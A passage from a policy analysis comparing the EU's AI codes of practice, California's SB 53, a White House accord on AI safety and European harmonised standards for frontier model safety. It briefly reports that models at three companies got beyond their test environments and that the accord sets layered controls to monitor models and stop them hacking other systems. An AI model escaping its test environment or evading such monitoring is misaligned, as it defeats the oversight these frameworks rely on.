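Companies can reuse their documents. California accepts a model's system card as the required report if the card contains the necessary information, and OpenAI uses one public framework for both the Code and SB 53.

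That overlap may have given parts of the Code some legal force in California. SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company copies a commitment from the Code into the framework it publishes for California, breaking that commitment could cost it up to $1 million, even though breaking the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine in the EU. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a court might decide that the penalty applies only to the parts of a framework that deal with catastrophic risk, which would leave out manipulation. This is still a more concrete way for the Code to have influence than anything in the legislative record, but it depends entirely on what companies choose to publish.

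### The EU's second code

Meta signed the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content in July 2026. This labelling code covers duties that began the following month, such as adding machine-readable marks and labelling deepfakes. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission and the AI Board assessed it, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026).

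Drafting began in November 2025 and companies were signing by late July 2026, so the process took less than nine months, slightly faster than for the first code. The second code was ready before the duties began, but companies again had little time to adapt.

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the second code had more than 180 names, compared with 26 for the General-Purpose AI Code at the same stage. Far more companies have labelling duties than train large models, and the duties are narrower, so the higher count does not show that the second code was more persuasive. The second code has one section for companies that provide generative AI systems and another for companies that use them, so Lufthansa and Getty Images could sign the section for users without promising anything about how to build a model. About half the signatories are small or recently founded.

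Under the 2024 Act, the AI Office already had to encourage codes on labelling, so the second code does not prove that officials thought the first had worked. The Commission's choice of method is better evidence, because the Act did not require independent experts to write the code or a forum for signatories afterwards. The Commission used independent experts again and expanded the forum, inviting signatories to join two task forces from September 2026. It evidently found the arrangement useful enough to keep, though it decided this before it had enforced the first code against anyone.

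### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
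- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, companies should also keep their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. The accord expressly covers training, so it avoids the argument over whether the AI Act applies before a model is released.

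The accord took about a week to write. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that he then drafted it himself. The commitments fit on one page. The Code's critics thought companies had too much influence over it, but none of those companies had written the Code.

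Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the Code, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the pledge. Meta signed the pledge but had not signed the Code. Because the pledge is a short text written by Meta's own chief executive and no regulator enforces it, Meta's signature is weak evidence of whether the company would accept the Code's commitments in another form.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

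The accord goes further than the Code on auditing. The Code normally relies on a company's own internal auditors to judge whether its risk management works, while an accord signatory would also have an outsider check it. However, the outside auditors have no deadline to finish. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the point is fair. The Code at least sets rules on the skills and independence of its outside evaluators.

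The four layers look similar to the Code's division of responsibility for risk. This is weak evidence that they were borrowed from the Code, because banks and other large companies have organised risk management in much the same way for years. The reporting on how Zuckerberg wrote the accord does not mention the Code.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". The task force adopted a charter in October and told companies to report incidents, but this did not turn the pledges into law. A company that misses the December deadline would face political embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. That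 may matter more to these companies than it would to companies in most other countries, but outsiders cannot rely on it.

State law might fill part of this gap. SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, California could seek a penalty. It could not penalise the company for failing to hire an auditor, unless the company had promised to do so in its framework.

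The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which the accord suggests might eventually become law. If that happens, the industry will have written the technical detail before legislators adopted it, roughly as happened with the EU's disinformation code.

### Who writes the detail elsewhere

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of early December 2026, would give more of this work to a federal agency. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, according to the newsletter Transformer, although the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None is known to rely on a code by independent experts. New York has also chosen an agency, since its new office can make rules under the RAISE Act, as Pozza and colleagues point out. California leaves more to the companies,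 which must describe how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and could cite the Code when they do.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves much of the detail to a government decree and ministry notices. Japan's 2025 law on AI has no fines and works mainly through government guidance. Neither law gives a code written by outside experts the role that such a code has in the EU.

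Britain has a closer parallel in online safety. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice for online platforms, and a platform that takes the recommended measures counts as complying with the duty they cover. Platforms can take other measures if they can show that these work. The Act gives companies stronger protection than the AI Code does, and it predates the Code by two years, so Britain cannot have learned this approach from the EU's experience with AI.

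## Expert-drafted codes or consensus standards for frontier safety

The EU has tried both methods under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code for general-purpose models in under a year, while the standards committee JTC 21 has been working on standards for high-risk AI systems since the Commission first requested them in May 2023. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the standards cover a much wider range of products and carry more legal weight, but it is probably the best evidence available on which method suits rules for the most capable models. So far codes have been faster, while standards offer firmer rights to take part and a stronger legal effect, but neither method has settled how much risk is acceptable.

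### Four positions

The experts who drafted the safety chapter argued that safety methods are still uncertain and the text needs regular revision, which is much of the case for codes. A small group of specialists can write down current good practice without waiting for everyone to agree. The Code's drafters published three drafts that anyone could read for free, and they could keep a requirement that companies disliked, such as outside testing before release.

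Bisconti and Galisai argue for standards because a legal duty to manage risk remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that an auditor can follow. Standards bodies also have formal procedures in which national members vote and the public can comment on drafts, and EU law requires the bodies to involve small firms, consumers and trade unions.

A third position is to start with a code and move to standards later, as the AI Act does. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues made a general argument for this sequence in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommended that regulators start with high-level principles, supervise companies closely, and probably make the rules more specific over time. Anderljung later helped draft the Code as a vice-chair. The Commission reasoned similarly when it decided to gather experience with the Code before requesting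 a standard for models.

The fourth position is that a legislator or an accountable regulator, rather than experts or standards bodies, should decide how safe is safe enough. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the Act's real rule-making would happen in standardisation, and they worried about the lack of democratic control. The same worry applies to a code drafted by 13 appointed experts. Aviation could be a model, since regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. On this view, the legislator or regulator should set comparable limits for AI, and engineers should work out how to meet them.

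### Time to a usable text

The Code took a little over 11 months from the call for participants to the final text. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took almost three and a half years from the Commission's first request, and more than two years from the Act's entry into force in August 2024.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. It sets out how a provider of AI systems should organise its work to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The postponed duties it supports begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have over a year to prepare. Under the original timetable, those duties would have begun about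 ten weeks before the standard took effect.

Explanations for the delay differ somewhat. JTC 21's secretariat pointed to the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting standards, in slides for member states (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December 2025 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The group working on risk management alone had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

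Both explanations matter for frontier safety. Even fewer people know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities than know how to manage the risks of a hiring tool, and many of these testing experts work for the companies whose models would be tested. A dozen or so of them are enough to draft a code, while a standard needs enough of them in each of many national delegations.

#### The October 2025 acceleration

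On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering any new JTC 21 project that was not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had gone through public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment on a draft. A standard for general-purpose models would therefore probably have had to wait, unless the Commission had asked for one.

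Two weeks later the boards adopted their "exceptional package". CEN-CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. If the national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the standards bodies could publish it without the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

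The November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that some of JTC 21's own experts raised concerns and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The newsletter does not specify the concerns, but the package has clear drawbacks. Working groups lose much of their control over the text, and a serious flaw that a country finds during the enquiry might remain in the published standard. CEN and CENELEC replied that the drafting group would only consolidate the drafts, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary.

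The bodies did not name the six drafts, but the state of four major standards gives a good idea of the results.

| Standard | Progress in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Approved in June | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (draft EN 18282) | Submitted for enquiry on 7 May | Listed for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging (draft EN 18229-1) | Submitted for enquiry on 28 May | Listed for 30 May 2027 |
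| Risk management (draft EN 18228) | German enquiry closed on 11 November | Not yet published |

The dates for the cybersecurity and logging drafts come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. Such dates can move, but both are already past the target. In December 2025 the committee expected the logging draft to reach the enquiry in January, so it slipped by four months even after the acceleration. Only the quality management standard was clearly on time, and the small drafting group deserves little credit for that because the working group had already agreed on the text by the first day of the board meeting.

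The package made the standards process more like the drafting of the Code, with a few experts writing and a larger group commenting. It kept the public enquiry, which lets outsiders comment on a nearly finished text, something participants in the Code never got to do.

### Company influence

Complaints about access during the drafting of the Code mostly concerned privileged meetings for model providers. In standards work, company employees can draft the text themselves. The complainant in a case before the European Ombudswoman proposed conflict-of-interest and transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and so deprive the process of technical expertise it badly needs.

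Unlike the Code's drafters, members of a standards committee can have financial interests in the outcome. This would matter more for frontier models than for most products, because if a dozen companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, the committee would depend heavily on their staff.

It is unclear how far companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission cited a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of participants. The complainant thinks a few large companies dominate the work. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The independent experts might also include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wanted consultants to disclose those clients.

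Civil society has permanent positions in JTC 21, which it lacked in the drafting of the Code. A representative of the trade union confederation chairs the inclusiveness group, and an organisation for small businesses leads the working group for the risk management and quality management standards. The EU also pays for some of civil society's participation. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work in all fields. Even so, these groups report that long procedures and high costs make it hard to take part.

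Companies had leverage over the Code because they could threaten not to sign it. A standard needs no signatures, but the process of writing one depends on consensus, so a determined minority can slow it down. A company that would rather have no detailed rules may prefer delay to any particular wording.

### Democratic legitimacy

Corporate Europe Observatory brought the case to the Ombudswoman on 16 July 2025, about a month after complaining about the Code's consultants. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so their drafting must be open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations.

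Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the first step of this argument. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The Commission accepted both rulings but argued that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal. It also said releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

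The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), she wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might also cover minutes and lists of participants.

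The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open and made several suggestions. Avoiding maladministration is a fairly low bar, and the decision does not establish that standards bodies are open enough to write safety rules for the whole public.

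| | The Code | Harmonised AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters | 13 named experts | Experts whose employers the public can't look up |
| Early drafts | Three public versions | Confidential |
| Nearly final text | Not open to public comment | Public enquiry |
| Minutes | Promised to participants but reportedly not shared | Confidential |
| Approval | Commission and AI Board assessed it | National standards bodies vote, then the Commission assesses |
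| Later objection | No formal procedure | Parliament or a member state can object formally |
| Access to the text | Free | Usually sold, but the Commission must disclose standards that form part of EU law |

The standards process provides stronger formal approval and rights to object, but the Code was more open in its early stages. Cost also limits who can read draft standards. The German standards body charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management (DIN, 2026), which is trivial for a company but discourages a student or small charity that only wants to read the proposed rules.

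National votes in standards bodies are also less democratic than they sound, because these bodies are private organisations whose delegates answer to national committees rather than voters. The AI Board represents governments, so its approval arguably gave the Code a stronger link to elected politicians, although the Board assessed a finished text rather than negotiating it line by line.

### Does a code only save time by avoiding hard questions?

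A sceptic could say that the Code was quick to write because it left the hardest decisions to companies. Its drafters didn't have to agree on how much cyber risk is acceptable or what result counts as passing a test. On this view, a standards committee would have had to settle these questions, which is why standards take years.

The Code's rule on accepting risk and JTC 21's draft standard on risk management deal with the same problem, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Under the Code, a company chooses its own risk tiers and safety margin and then decides whether the risks are acceptable.

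The draft standard, EN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. DIN's *AI Risk Management* adds that the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company with a hiring tool, for example, would have to decide in advance whether the tool may wrongly reject 1% or 5% of qualified applicants, because the standard would not set a limit.

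So the slower standards process left the same question open. DIN's project record for the standard begins in April 2024, and the draft reached the enquiry only in May 2026. The sceptic is right that the Code avoids the question, but avoiding it can't explain why the Code was faster.

JTC 21 has a better reason than the Code's drafters for not setting limits, though. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a general standard cannot set one limit for every sector, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose general standards for methods, with separate sector "profiles" that add the limits. The Code's safety chapter covers only a few companies, which build broadly similar models, so its drafters could have written something close to such a profile, with common tests or thresholds, but they largely chose not to.

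On other points, standards should be more precise than the Code. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. Many of the Code's measures would have difficulty meeting it because words like "appropriate" are open to interpretation. But JTC 21's drafts also had difficulty. When the Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025, one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

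The first finished standard doesn't settle whether expert-drafted codes or consensus standards are better suited to frontier safety. The table of contents in a draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists subjects such as management responsibility, documentation, changes to AI systems and reporting of serious incidents. These are closer to the Code's governance commitments than to a test of what a model can do.

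Bisconti and Galisai suggest how a standard could make such tests more comparable. It would require measured properties to stay stable under controlled changes, rather than require identical outputs, and laboratories would report how much their results vary between runs. Companies would supply a test environment in which outsiders could repeat the tests.

In the earlier example, a model broke into one simulated network when it used its developer's tools and two when it used an outside firm's. A standard along these lines could specify the networks, the tools and the number of attempts, and require a range of results instead of a single score. The AI Office could then compare two companies' models even if the standard set no pass mark. Such comparisons are hard under the Code because companies choose their own tiers.

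The fourth position gains some support from the fact that two very different processes have both left the acceptable level of risk to companies. This suggests that neither experts nor standards committees feel entitled to set it. A regulator would have the authority to do so but might not know enough. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of data about failures, while nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely a given model is to enable a biological attack. A numerical limit could make the risk seem more precisely known than it is, or lead companies to choose whatever assumptions keep them below the limit.

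More modest public rules seem feasible now, such as GovAI's proposals for a common reporting format and a named response to each capability threshold. These rules would still need technical advice, so the fourth position would probably work better as an addition to a code or standard than as a replacement.

### Ability to keep up

European standards take six years to develop on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The article reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut this to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to help show that they comply. It would also clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which it writes itself.

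Four years is still far too long to wait for a test of frontier models. A standard requested in 2022 and developed at that pace would have reflected what experts knew before ChatGPT. Supporters of standards can reply that only the method needs to last. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require companies to refresh their collections of simulated attacks regularly, which would update the tests without changing the standard's text. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, a standard could require a company to release its model in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

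The Code should be easier to change, but this is still mostly untested. The AI Office has not revised the text since July 2025 and has instead issued guidance and discussed interpretations with signatories. The first full review, due by summer 2027, will be a better test, especially if the AI Office wants something stricter than the companies do.

### Uptake and recognition abroad

Most of the leading American developers signed the Code, but Meta and the main Chinese companies did not. There is no comparable measure of uptake for the AI standards, because companies don't sign standards and the duties that EN 18286 supports have not begun. The effect of EN 18286 on companies' behaviour is therefore unknown.

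Supporters expect standards to gain wider acceptance outside the EU than an EU code would. CEN and CENELEC can develop texts jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, and a Chinese developer might accept an ISO test method more readily than an EU document. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government.

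The AI Act's own standards are a partial counterexample. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed when JTC 21 began drafting EN 18286. The Commission found it unsuitable for the Act, partly because it defines "risk" differently. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard, though it included a table showing how the two correspond. International recognition seems most realistic for test methods and security measures, which depend less on the wording of a particular law.

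### A British code that became a standard

Britain's AI cyber security code shows how the third position can work. The government consulted on a draft in the summer of 2024 and published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It had planned from the start to take the text to ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, along with CEN and CENELEC.

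| Date | Text | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Draft British code | 12 principles |
| January 2025 | Final British code | 13 principles, with a new one on disposing of data and models |
| April 2025 | ETSI technical specification, TS 104 223 | The same 13 principles, divided into detailed provisions |
| December 2025 | European Standard, EN 304 223 | The same basic structure, approved by national standards organisations |

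The largest visible change to the code's content came during the British consultation, before ETSI took over. Converting the code into a standard was easy because it already used the controlled vocabulary of standards and dealt with fairly settled practices, such as modelling threats, protecting the supply chain and installing security updates.

ETSI turned the British code into a European Standard in about 11 months. JTC 21's own cybersecurity standard, which covers some of the same topics, was still unfinished a year later. The Commission reviewed a draft of it in late 2025 and decided that it needed many improvements before it could give companies a presumption of conformity, so the drafters largely rewrote it. ETSI's standard did not have to meet that test, because the Commission had not requested it for the AI Act. This suggests that much of the delay comes from giving a standard legal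 effect, not only from reaching consensus.

The security commitment is the part of the EU Code best suited to a consensus standard. Measures such as encrypting model weights are established practices that an auditor can verify. A standards body could probably turn the commitment into a standard within a year or two if the Commission asked for one, especially if the drafters started from the Code's appendix.

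Tests for loss of control or large-scale manipulation are much less mature, as the lack of manipulation tiers in OpenAI's and Microsoft's public frameworks suggests. A standard on those subjects would either repeat the Code's general wording or prescribe a method that researchers might soon abandon. There is little reason to delay a harmonised standard for the security measures until these tests mature, since such a standard can cover some duties while companies keep using the Code for the rest.
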